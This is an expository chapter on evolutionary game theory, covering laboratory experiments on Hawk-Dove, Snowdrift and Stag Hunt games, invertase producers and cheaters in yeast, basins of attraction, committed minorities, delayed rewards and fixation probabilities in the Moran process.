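*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) compared a single population with two populations, using the same people and payoffs. Two Doves earned 9 each, two Hawks earned nothing, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. With Dove as the cooperative move, x* is 1/3.

The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had twenty two-minute periods, in which players could switch between moves labelled A and B whenever they liked. They earned money continuously at a rate that depended on all their opponents' current moves. Their opponents were everyone else in the session for ten periods and only the players in the other half of the session for the other ten. The instructions described both arrangements, but the players never learned which one applied, and their screens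 looked the same in both. The computer chose each player's first move at random in every period.

The table shows predictions and estimates for the end of a period:

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Dove | 33% | 31% | 50% | 42% |
| Gap between the two halves of the session | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
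| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With one population, the 21-point gap is what chance alone produces when two groups of six play the mixture. Play reached the mixture within seconds, and the results closely match theory. With two populations, the groups shifted towards opposite choices but had not fully separated after two minutes. On average, one player in the mostly Hawk group still chose Dove, and one or two in the mostly Dove group still chose Hawk.

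Short-lived vendettas may plausibly explain why the separation was incomplete. In the two-population periods, especially the later ones, the overall share of Hawks jumped at first and then declined, and Oprea and colleagues tentatively read the jump as a sign of such vendettas. Players in the Dove group had reason to resist, since full separation would leave them with 3 while the Hawk group got 15. They also gained less from choosing their better move than players in the Hawk group did.

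The random first moves sometimes put one group clearly above the equilibrium share of Hawks and the other clearly below it, which made it possible to test whether starting shares affect which group gives way. The groups ended in the same roles as in the previous period in 17 of 19 cases when the starting shares matched those roles, but in only 9 of 20 when the starting shares reversed them. Both the starting shares and the players' history therefore affected the outcome, whereas change in the replicator equation depends only on the current shares.

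Most players in the one-population periods kept mainly to one move instead of switching between the two in the equilibrium proportions. This supports interpreting a mixed equilibrium as a population in which different individuals play different moves. Only about 60 per cent were using the move with the higher payoff at any moment, but the two payoffs were almost equal by then, so choosing the worse move made little difference.

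Continuous play seems to have been important to these results. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 simultaneous rounds, two-population groups came within one player of full separation in only 14 per cent of cases.

### Students in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared Snowdrift directly with the Prisoner's Dilemma. They put 96 students at the University of Lausanne into anonymous pairs, and 24 pairs played each game for 12 rounds without knowing when it would end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs were R = 300, S = −100, T = 400 and P = 0, and in Snowdrift they were R = 200, S = 100, T = 300 and P = 0. The four payoffs average 150 in both games. Players received Monopoly money, and the four highest earners in each game won between 10 and 40 Swiss francs.

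Students cooperated in 48 per cent of choices in Snowdrift and 29 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with single-round predictions of 50 per cent and zero. The difference between the games is large and in the expected direction, but the close match in Snowdrift is weak evidence for the equilibrium, because players choosing at random would also cooperate half the time. The Hawk-Dove experiment is a stricter test because its predicted share is one third, not one half. Each Lausanne student also played the same partner throughout, so the average may reflect how partners responded to each other.

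Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Snowdrift, but they compared their results with theoretical values and had no group that played only once. The visitors to the Barcelona fair, whose partners changed every round, also cooperated 29 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People may therefore cooperate at about this rate even without repetition.

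Pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there was no significant difference in Snowdrift. One theory in the social sciences implies the reverse. It holds that men defect mainly from greed and women mainly from fear, so the sexes should differ in Snowdrift, where greed is the only reason to defect. Some of the groups had as few as five pairs, so the finding needs to be replicated before it can count for much against that theory.

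### When cooperation is a matter of degree

A driver can also shovel a little or a lot. Let investment range from 0 to 1. A driver who invests y with a partner who invests z earns B(y + z) − C(y), where the benefit B depends on the total work and the cost C only on the driver's own. The simplest interesting case uses quadratic functions:

B(u) = b₁u + b₂u² and C(y) = c₁y + c₂y².

The numbers b₂ and c₂ describe how the benefit and cost curves bend. A negative value means that each additional unit of work brings less benefit, or costs less, than the one before. In a Snowdrift game, b₂ must be negative.

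Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback analysed this game in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004). They started with a population in which everyone invests the same amount and added rare mutants who invest slightly more or less. Selection favours higher investment if one driver's extra work brings that driver more benefit than cost, and lower investment otherwise. The two balance at

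z* = (b₁ − c₁) / (2c₂ − 4b₂).

If z* lies between 0 and 1 and 2b₂ is less than c₂, the population moves towards z* from either side. Once everyone invests z*, a mutant who invests d more or d less earns (b₂ − c₂)d² more than the rest. If b₂ is less than c₂, this is negative, so mutants do worse and the population stays uniform. If b₂ is greater than c₂, mutants do better and the population splits into high and low investors. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, gives the full condition for a split as 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0.

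A split therefore requires the cost curve to flatten faster than the benefit curve. High investors' last units of work then add little to their costs, while low investors avoid the first units, which add more. Selection can lead a population to a point and then split it there because the value of a driver's own work falls at different rates in the two cases. When the whole population invests more, a driver's partners also do more work, so the value falls quickly. When a lone mutant invests more, its partners work no harder than before, so the value falls more slowly. The same level of investment can therefore attract a uniform population and still be the worst choice for an individual within it.

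With quadratic functions, the two groups move apart until one invests everything and the other nothing. So the cooperators and defectors of ordinary Snowdrift can evolve from a population in which everyone was alike. Doebeli and Hauert call this the "Tragedy of the Commune" and suggest that it could cause conflict over fairness in human societies.

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, studied the reverse process. They started with full investors and non-investors in a stable mixture and let investment change in small steps. If c₂ is greater than b₂, high investors gain by investing slightly less and low investors by investing slightly more, so the groups approach each other and merge at z*. One group may die out on the way, but the other still evolves to z*. This always happens if each additional unit of investment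 costs more than the last, because c₂ is then positive and b₂ is negative.

Two of their simulated games show how little the four payoffs of the ordinary game determine here. In one, b₁ = 6, b₂ = −1.4, c₁ = 4.8 and c₂ = −1.6. In the other, b₁ = 7, b₂ = −1.7, c₁ = 4.6 and c₂ = −1. If players can invest only 0 or 1, both are Snowdrift games with a stable mixture at one half. If they can invest any amount, z* is also one half in both, but the outcomes differ:

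| | Game that splits | Game that merges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invests 0.5: average payoff | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| A rare player who invests 0 or 1 in that population | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| Half invest 0 and half invest 1: average payoff | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| A rare player who invests 0.5 in that population | 2.25 | 2.83 |

In the game that splits, extreme investors can invade the uniform population, but moderate investors can't invade the mixture. In the game that merges, the reverse is true. Splitting lowers everyone's payoff from 2.60 to 2.30, even though each step towards it benefits the individual who takes it. Merging raises the payoff from 2.65 to 3.25, still below the 3.6 everyone would earn by investing fully.

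The mixture in the ordinary game is thus stable against full cooperators and full defectors, but not necessarily against players who do part of the work. This applies when players vary the *amount* they invest. If they instead vary the *probability* of investing everything, every probability earns the same against a population that cooperates with probability x*, so selection neither splits the population nor holds it together in the way described here.

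### Sugar and cheating in yeast

Baker's yeast can feed on sucrose by secreting invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. Making the enzyme takes resources. According to the review *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the splitting takes place near the cell wall, and the cell captures only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugars. The rest drift away and feed any cell nearby.

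Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009) made a strain that produces no invertase and grew it with producers in well-mixed cultures, starting with different shares of producers. In most cases the two strains approached an equilibrium at which both survived. "It doesn't matter where you start," Gore told MIT News (*The games microbes play*). Convergence on a mixture from different starts distinguishes Snowdrift from the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

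*Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on the experiments, attributes coexistence to nonlinear benefits, because a little sugar helps a starving cell greatly and a well-fed one hardly at all. If growth were proportional to sugar, the payoffs would be additive and one strain would always win, so keeping 1 per cent of the sugar does not explain coexistence on its own.

In a made-up example, each cell has 1 unit of sugar available when everyone produces, growth equals the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and making invertase reduces growth by 0.012. A lone producer keeps 1 per cent of its sugar, or 0.01 units, and grows at √0.01 = 0.1, well above the 0.012 it loses. When nearly everyone produces, keeping that 1 per cent adds only 0.005 to growth, which is less than the loss. Producers therefore do better than non-producers when rare and worse when common, and the two strains balance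 at about 17 per cent producers. If producers kept 2 per cent, the balance would shift to about 70 per cent. If growth were proportional to sugar and producers kept 1 per cent, the same loss would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The type of game can therefore depend on small quantities. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes how changing the cost of invertase and the share of sugar that producers capture can make producers win, die out or coexist with the other strain. Consistent with this, *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperation spread in yeast as producers kept more of the resource.

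Ordinary yeast also adjusts its invertase production, which glucose suppresses, so cells produce the enzyme mainly when others are not already supplying sugar. This is close to the best reply in Snowdrift, which is to do the opposite of one's partner. The experiments contradicted theory on one point, as spatial structure always helped the producers but often reduces cooperation in models of Snowdrift.

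*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* objects to describing invertase production as cooperation. The label led researchers to expect that non-producers would win, although producers grow faster than non-producers when each is alone on sucrose. On this view, coexistence needs no special explanation. The objection is valid against anyone who assumed a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it fits Snowdrift well. The producers' faster growth when surrounded by non-producers is their advantage when rare, S − P. Explaining why producers don't take over completely also requires the non-producers' advantage when producers are common.

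### How often does nature play Snowdrift?

Doebeli and Hauert argue that biologists have relied too heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They think Snowdrift may apply whenever an individual shares in the benefit its act creates for others. Besides yeast, their possible examples are bacteria that secrete enzymes against antibiotics, lions that defend a territory together, and meerkats that watch for predators. A meerkat may do best to stand guard if no other animal is doing so, because it also needs to avoid being eaten.

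The argument is right that many cooperative acts benefit the actor, which the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with additive payoffs leaves out. But Snowdrift requires the actor's benefit to exceed the cost when nobody else cooperates and to fall below it when everyone else does. If b = 4 and c = 5, a driver who shovels alone still gets home, but the cost exceeds the benefit and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the actor's benefit exceeds the cost whatever others do, the game is Harmony.

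Showing that an interaction is a Snowdrift game takes two measurements: how a rare cooperator fares among defectors, and how a rare defector fares among cooperators. Microbiologists can make both by mixing strains, as Turner and Chao did with viruses. In the field, even ranking the four payoffs is hard, as Hauert acknowledges on his tutorial website, EvoLudo. For example, some fish leave their shoal to inspect a predator, and biologists have disagreed over whether this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift or by-product mutualism. Snowdrift is a reasonable hypothesis for most of the animals on Doebeli and Hauert's list, but it still needs this kind of test.

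Gore suggested that differences among wild yeasts in their number of invertase genes might reflect the coexistence seen in his laboratory cultures. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one produced invertase. The only genetic variants were three strains from sugar-rich nectar, which carried extra copies of the gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences in the local supply of sucrose could explain that pattern without cheating. The yeast experiments show that producers and non-producers can coexist when grown together, but non-producers may be rare or absent in the wild.

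## Stag Hunt: the threshold between two stable outcomes

In the Stag Hunt used as the running example, the threshold x* = 2/3 separates two basins of attraction. A population that starts with 66 per cent stag hunters ends up all hunting hare, while one that starts with 67 per cent ends up all hunting stag. Stag hunting's basin therefore has size 1 − x*, or one third, and hare hunting's has size x*, or two thirds.

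As a population shifts towards hare hunting, its average payoff drops below its final level and then recovers. The average is 2.48 when 60 per cent hunt stag, 1.92 when 17 per cent do, and 2 when nobody does. The dip occurs because the last stag hunters usually catch nothing.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on how players might choose between equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten ranked equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Here the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates because it gives each hunter 4, while the hare equilibrium gives each 2. Risk dominance compares how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses R − T = 1, and a hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses P − S = 2. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant because the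 loss from leaving it is larger.

The risk-dominant strategy, which is the better reply to a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, also has the larger basin of attraction. Stag hunting is risk-dominant if R − T is greater than P − S. The threshold x* = (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)] is below one half under exactly the same condition, so stag hunting then has the larger basin.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains why Harsanyi and Selten think an even chance matters, even though hunters may have better information about each other. An outside observer doesn't know how likely each hunter thinks the partner is to hunt stag, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter who puts that probability above two thirds hunts stag, so the observer expects each hunter to do so with probability one third, the size of stag's basin.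 Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 4/3 on average and hunting hare earns 7/3. Hunters who share the observer's forecast therefore choose hare.

Van Damme and Carlsson find the assumption of equally likely beliefs somewhat ad hoc. They had earlier reached the same result for two players by assuming slight uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, and a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, but each hunter misjudges the hare's value slightly. Occasionally a hare is worth more than 4, or less than nothing, and then the choice is obvious. A hunter who puts the hare at just under 4 faces about an even chance that the other puts it above 4 and will chase it. Hunting stag then earns about 2 on average at most, so this hunter chases the hare too. Hare is therefore the better choice at slightly lower estimates as well, and the same reasoning applies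 step by step down to 2. By the same reasoning, starting from a worthless hare, stag is the better choice at every estimate up to 2. Hunters therefore hunt stag when the hare seems worth less than 2, which is when stag is risk dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, although they knew the justification was questionable. Under their full theory, the hunters in the running game hunt the stag. Van Damme and Carlsson test that ranking with a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both gain if you both accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

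### A more valuable stag lowers the mixed equilibrium

Suppose the stag gets fatter and R rises, while the other payoffs stay the same:

| Share of the stag, R | Probability of stag in the mixed equilibrium, x* | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium | Size of stag's basin, 1 − x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.80 |

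The numbers in the second column follow from the indifference condition. The more a stag is worth, the less likely the partner's help has to be for stag to be as good a bet as hare. The numbers are absurd as a forecast of what hunters do, because they imply that hunters hunt stag less often as stags become more valuable, and earn less as a result.

The same column makes sense as a threshold. A more valuable stag is worth hunting even with fewer willing partners, so stag hunting can spread from a smaller initial group of stag hunters. If a hare is worth b whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth a, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the threshold is b/a.

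This paradox does not arise in Snowdrift, where raising R from 3 to 3.5 raises the mixed equilibrium from 0.67 to 0.8. In both games, a higher R makes cooperating more worthwhile at every share of cooperators above zero. In Snowdrift, the cooperator's advantage shrinks as cooperators spread, so with a higher R it takes more of them to bring the advantage down to zero. In the Stag Hunt, the advantage grows as cooperators spread, so it takes fewer of them to bring it up to zero. The mixed equilibrium is a sensible prediction of behaviour only where selection leads to it.

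### Basin size is not a probability

A basin of one third means a one-in-three chance that stag hunting wins only if every starting share is equally likely, and there is seldom a reason to think so. In a very large population descended in equal numbers from twenty founders, at least fourteen founders must hunt stag for the population to start above the threshold. The chance of that is 6 per cent if each founder hunts stag with probability 0.5, and 61 per cent if the probability is 0.7. With thousands of founders, the two chances would be close to 0 and 100 per cent, although stag's basin is one third in every case.

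The effect of enlarging stag's basin of attraction depends on where populations start. Suppose they always start with between 40 and 50 per cent stag hunters. Increasing the basin from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, but every population still starts below it and ends up hunting hare. Increasing the basin from 0.45 to 0.65 lowers the threshold from 0.55 to 0.35, so every population now starts above it and ends up hunting stag instead of hare.

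Basin size is still useful because it measures how much players can doubt that others will hunt stag before hunting hare becomes the better choice. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the starting share of stag hunters, which depends on what people expect of each other before they have played the game.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (working paper 2020, journal version 2021), Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim tested how well these ideas predict behaviour. They define the size of stag's basin as the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. This equals 1 − x*, the probability of hare in the mixed equilibrium. To compare games with different payoffs, they divide the losses R − T and P − S by R − P to get Λ and λ, so the basin is Λ/(Λ + λ). In the running game, Λ is 1/2 and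 λ is 1, so the basin is again one third.

They first pooled data from eight earlier experiments, which covered 18 treatments with different payoffs, 90 sessions and 970 people. Participants could not communicate, and they changed partners between periods. Hare was risk dominant in 14 of the treatments and stag in only two. By period 8, the last period that all the experiments reached, most people hunted stag in the two treatments where it was risk dominant. Across all 18 treatments, stag hunting was more common where its basin of attraction was larger, and this relation grew stronger with experience.

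But among the treatments with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share hunting stag in period 8 ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Some sessions reached 100 per cent even though hare was risk dominant. Basin size doesn't explain all of this variation either, since stag rates differed widely among treatments with a basin of 0.2. Part of the reason seems to be that stag hunting was more common in experiments where the same pairs met more often.

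The earlier experiments covered a narrow range of basins, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own. Seventy Brown University undergraduates played sixteen stag hunts at once, on one screen, for fifteen periods, with a new partner in each period. R was always 90 and P was 60, while T and S varied. When T is below P, as in half of these games, a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts hare too, which doesn't alter the condition for a threshold. Each entry below gives the size of stag's basin, then the percentage of players who chose stag in the first and last periods:

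| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 25 | 0.76: 84 → 97 | 0.68: 81 → 96 | 0.62: 73 → 91 | 0.57: 63 → 57 |
| T = 45 | 0.69: 84 → 96 | 0.60: 74 → 80 | 0.53: 59 → 40 | 0.47: 43 → 19 |
| T = 65 | 0.56: 73 → 84 | 0.45: 56 → 36 | 0.38: 47 → 20 | 0.33: 44 → 10 |
| T = 85 | 0.20: 60 → 50 | 0.14: 51 → 21 | 0.11: 39 → 11 | 0.09: 40 → 9 |

Payoff dominance alone would predict entries near 100 in every game. Risk dominance predicts the results better, since most players finished on stag in seven of the eight games where stag was risk dominant and in none of the others. But it does not predict how many players finish on stag, and it ranks one pair of games in the wrong order. In the risk-dominant game with a basin of 0.53, 40 per cent finished on stag, compared with 50 per cent in the game with a basin of only 0.20. Results also differed between sessions of the same game.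 With T = 25 and S = 10, one group ended above 90 per cent stag and another below 20.

The first-period figures can also be used to test the threshold. In 13 of the 16 games, the share of stag hunters rose if it started above the threshold (1 minus the basin size) and fell if it started below. In the other three games, it started above the threshold but fell. The figures average four separate sessions, some of which may have started on the other side of the threshold, but all three exceptions were shifts towards hare. Players seem to keep hunting stag only when the share of stag hunters is somewhat higher than the threshold implies.

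An experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues counts against risk aversion as the explanation, provided its payment scheme works as intended. Another seventy students played for points that counted as percentage chances of winning $35, so even a player who dislikes gambling with money should maximise expected points. They behaved almost the same as the earlier players.

Students who played just one of the games in every period were more likely to hunt stag than those who had the sixteen-game screen. This was true both of the game with a basin of 0.60 and of the one with a basin of 0.38, where the share of stag hunters rose with experience even though hare was risk dominant. Because Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the screen was too complicated, they also ran single games with five possible moves instead of two, and the results were much the same as in the ordinary single games. On the sixteen-game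 screen, players were more likely to choose stag at first if the neighbouring games had larger stag basins. People apparently carry expectations over from one game to another, so a game's own payoffs don't fully determine where play starts.

### When mistakes are cheap

Two games can have the same threshold but punish mistakes very differently. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games with R = 45, S = 0 and a threshold of 0.8. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 periods. What differed was the "optimization premium", the sum of the two losses R − T and P − S:

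| T | P | Threshold | Optimization premium | Stag's lead over hare when a share x hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 0.8 | 50 | 50x − 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 25x − 20 |
| 42 | 12 | 0.8 | 15 | 15x − 12 |

Under the replicator equation, populations that start at the same point follow the same path in all three games, but they take more than three times as long in the third game as in the first. The players behaved roughly as this implies. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann 2006), a survey of coordination failure in experiments, reports that play converged faster and responded more strongly to experience when the premium was larger. First choices also differed between the games, which the equation doesn't model.

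A low premium may also explain the most surprising result in the sixteen-game table. In the game with T = 85 and S = 40, the stag basin is only 0.20, yet half the players were still hunting stag at the end. This game's premium, 25, is the lowest of the sixteen, so players had little incentive to choose hare.

However, the three games also differ in how safe hare is. Depending on what the partner does, a hare hunter's payoff varies by 5 in the first game and by 30 in the third, while a stag hunter's varies by 45 in all three. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes an experiment that separates the two factors. Raising the premium while keeping the strategies' relative variability constant had no effect on how often people chose each one. Making hare relatively safer at a constant premium sharply increased hare hunting. But a higher premium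 again made players more responsive to what had happened earlier. The premium's effect on the speed of adjustment therefore seems more robust than any effect on which strategy players choose.

### Where the starting share comes from

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, discusses two games that have the same values on all these measures, including a threshold of 0.54. In the first game, 64 per cent of players chose stag in round 1 and 50 per cent in round 75. In the second, the figures were 81 and 88 per cent. The payoffs of the two equilibria differed more in the second game, and Silva concludes that people weigh the size of the reward against the risk. In an analysis of ten experiments with 33 payoff structures, a measure built on this trade-off predicted choices better than risk dominance did.

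Such a gap can matter without moving the threshold. Adding the same amount to R and T leaves R − T, and therefore the threshold, unchanged, but it makes the stag equilibrium more attractive. If this leads people to expect more stag hunting, it raises the starting share of stag hunters. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) found evidence that expectations play this role by having people play single games without feedback and asking what they thought others would do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each affected choices independently, and differences in people's beliefs about others accounted for most of both effects.

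People hunt stag more often when they have reason to be confident that their partner will too. In one experiment that Devetag and Ortmann review, 30 per cent of players hunted stag in the first round when they expected a new partner each round, and 60 per cent did when they knew they would keep the same one. In another, players usually hunted hare when they could not communicate, but letting both players announce their intentions eliminated the failure to coordinate on stag.

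Talk is less convincing when T is greater than P, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. In the running game, a hare hunter earns 3 if the partner goes after the stag and 2 if not. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore has a reason to promise to hunt stag. When T equals P, a hare hunter gains nothing from this lie. Experiments comparing the two kinds of game support Aumann's argument.

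People can also learn to expect stag hunting across different games. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts. The value of the hare changed at random every round, and the labels of the moves changed too. When hare was risk dominant, players chose stag 65 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent in the last ten. They couldn't repeat a move that had worked, and a convention of aiming for the best joint outcome spread instead. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) replicated the result and found that play converged on stag when such a convention emerged.

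Devetag and Ortmann conclude from evidence like this that failure to reach the better equilibrium is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That seems too strong, because many of the sixteen games ended with nearly everyone hunting hare. Their survey does show that experimenters can often prevent the failure easily by letting people talk, stay with a partner or build up a shared history.

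### Committed minorities

A population that has settled on hare hunting will switch to stag hunting only if something lifts the share of stag hunters over the threshold. Random mutation can eventually do this in a finite population. A group of people who hunt stag whatever the payoff might also do it. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect of such commitment in all three games. In their model of a very large population, one fixed share of people always cooperates and another always defects. Everyone else switches towards whichever move currently has the higher payoff, at a speed proportional to the difference in payoffs.

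With the running payoffs, and with everyone who is not committed defecting at the start, the model leads to these final shares of cooperators:

| Committed cooperators | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committed cooperators keep the rate of cooperation from falling below their own share of the population, but they don't lead anyone else to cooperate. When they make up 20 per cent of the population, they earn 0.6 each and everyone else earns 1.8. If everyone defected, each would earn 1.

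In Snowdrift, the other players cancel out the effect of committed cooperators. If 40 per cent of drivers always shovel, the rest shovel just enough to bring the total to two thirds, the same as if no one were committed. Committed cooperators raise the total only when they make up more than two thirds of the population, and then nobody else shovels. Similarly, committed defectors don't change the total unless they make up more than one third of the population.

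Committed cooperators lead others to cooperate only in the Stag Hunt, and only when the share of the population hunting stag is above the threshold. In the running example, committed stag hunters must make up more than two thirds of the population if everyone else starts out hunting hare, but only more than one third if half of the others start out hunting stag. A minority can convert a population of hare hunters by itself only if the threshold is below one half, which means that stag is risk dominant.

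In the running game, it takes fewer committed hare hunters to block stag hunting than committed stag hunters to force it. Once committed hare hunters exceed one third of the population, the share of stag hunters can never reach the threshold, and everyone who is free to choose ends up hunting hare. Huang and colleagues describe this as the Stag Hunt degenerating into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The committed fraction needed to block stag hunting equals the size of stag's basin, and the fraction needed to force it equals the size of hare's.

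Smaller groups of committed stag hunters can still help if people's choices also fluctuate at random. A run of chance switches may then carry the population over the threshold, and committed hunters shorten the distance to it. In the model, the average wait grows exponentially with the total pull of selection that the fluctuations must overcome. With the running payoffs and a committed share n, that pull is proportional to (2/3 − n)². Raising n from zero to one third halves the distance and cuts the pull to a quarter. A wait proportional to e⁸ would then become proportional to e², about 400 times shorter.

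The model does not explain why anyone would stay committed. In the running example, stag hunters who make up 20 per cent of the population earn 0.8 while hare hunters earn 2.2, so selection would remove the stag hunters if it could act on commitment. Huang and colleagues also simulated hunters moving around a grid, where the most committed usually earned less than more flexible ones. Commitment lowered the whole group's earnings when two hunters were enough to catch a stag, because flexible hunters could do that without help from committed ones and changed targets more quickly.

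### Delayed rewards

The threshold can also move without any change in the payoffs. The replicator equation assumes that success increases a strategy's share at once, but young animals need time to mature, and some seeds lie in the ground for years. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (Fic, Bastian and colleagues, 2024) adds such a delay by keeping offspring in a "kindergarten" until they are old enough to play, for an average time that depends on the parent's strategy.

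Offspring that arrive later make up a smaller share of the population because it grows in the meantime. If the population grows at rate g and a strategy's offspring wait for an average time τ, the effect on that strategy's share is the same as dividing its payoffs by 1 + gτ. Time is measured in average adult lifespans, and payoffs are offspring per unit of time.

Fic and colleagues use a Stag Hunt in which a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 3, so that the threshold without delay is 0.6. Suppose only the stag hunters' offspring have to wait. At the threshold the population grows at rate 3 − 1 = 2, since hare hunters have 3 offspring per lifespan and then die. The two strategies do equally well when 5x/(1 + 2τ) = 3, which puts the threshold at

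x* = 0.6(1 + 2τ).

If stag hunters' offspring wait a tenth of a lifespan, the threshold rises to 0.72. If they wait a third of a lifespan, it reaches 1 and stag's basin disappears, so the population behaves as if it were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If hare hunters' offspring wait instead, the threshold falls, to 0.35 for a wait of one lifespan. It never falls below 0.2, because when stag hunters are that share of the population, they have only just enough offspring to replace themselves. Equal delays for both strategies leave the threshold unchanged.

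The same discount can also help cooperators in the other two games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, full cooperation becomes stable if defectors' offspring wait more than a third of a lifespan and cooperators' offspring don't wait at all. Universal defection also remains stable, so the game now works like a Stag Hunt, with a threshold of two thirds cooperators when the wait is one lifespan. In a Snowdrift game with R = 4, S = 3, T = 5 and P = 0, the stable mixture without delay contains 75 per cent cooperators, but cooperators take over completely if defectors' offspring wait just over a twelfth of a lifespan. All of these shifts depend on population growth. When population size is constant, g is zero and late offspring count as much as early ones.

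## Finite populations, chance and mutation

Under the replicator equation, a lone stag hunter's strategy dies out among hare hunters because its share of the population is below the threshold. In a population of a hundred, it has a small chance of spreading, since the stag hunter and its offspring may happen to reproduce enough to push the strategy's share past the threshold. Chance can also eliminate a type that selection favours. In a finite population, the game therefore only makes some outcomes more likely than others, and they can take a short or very long time to occur.

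### The Moran process

The standard model of such a population is the Moran process. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) adapt it to games in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*. The population has a fixed size N, and i of its members cooperate. At each step everyone plays everyone else, and payoffs determine fitness. One individual then reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring plays the same strategy and replaces a random member of the population.

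The number of cooperators can therefore change by at most one per step. It rises when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls in the opposite case. If a cooperator's fitness is fᵢ and a defector's is gᵢ, a fall is γᵢ = gᵢ/fᵢ times as likely as a rise. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over. The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant do so, and for a lone cooperator it is

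ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the last term multiplies all N − 1 ratios.

If the game has no effect on fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. A neutral mutant has this probability because one of the N lineages must eventually take over, and all are equally likely to. Selection favours a takeover if ρ is above this neutral benchmark and opposes it if ρ is below.

Suppose four hunters play a Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, and fitness equals the average payoff. The ratio of a hare hunter's fitness to a stag hunter's is 7/3 with one stag hunter, 1 with two and 9/13 with three. A lone stag hunter therefore takes over with probability 1/(1 + 7/3 + 7/3 + 21/13), or 0.137, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters with probability 0.222. Both are below a neutral mutant's chance of 0.25, so selection opposes change in either direction.

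### The one-third law

Most games affect only part of an organism's reproductive success. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues allowed for this in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* by setting fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. In the replicator equation, w changes only how fast the frequencies of strategies change, but in a finite population it also affects the probability that a strategy takes over.

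When selection is so weak that N × w is much less than 1, it favours a lone cooperator's takeover if

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

In a large population, this simplifies to R + 2S > T + 2P. In a Stag Hunt, this means the threshold x* must be below one third, which is known as the one-third law. Nowak and colleagues applied it to reciprocators invading a population of defectors, but it holds for any two strategies that are best replies to themselves.

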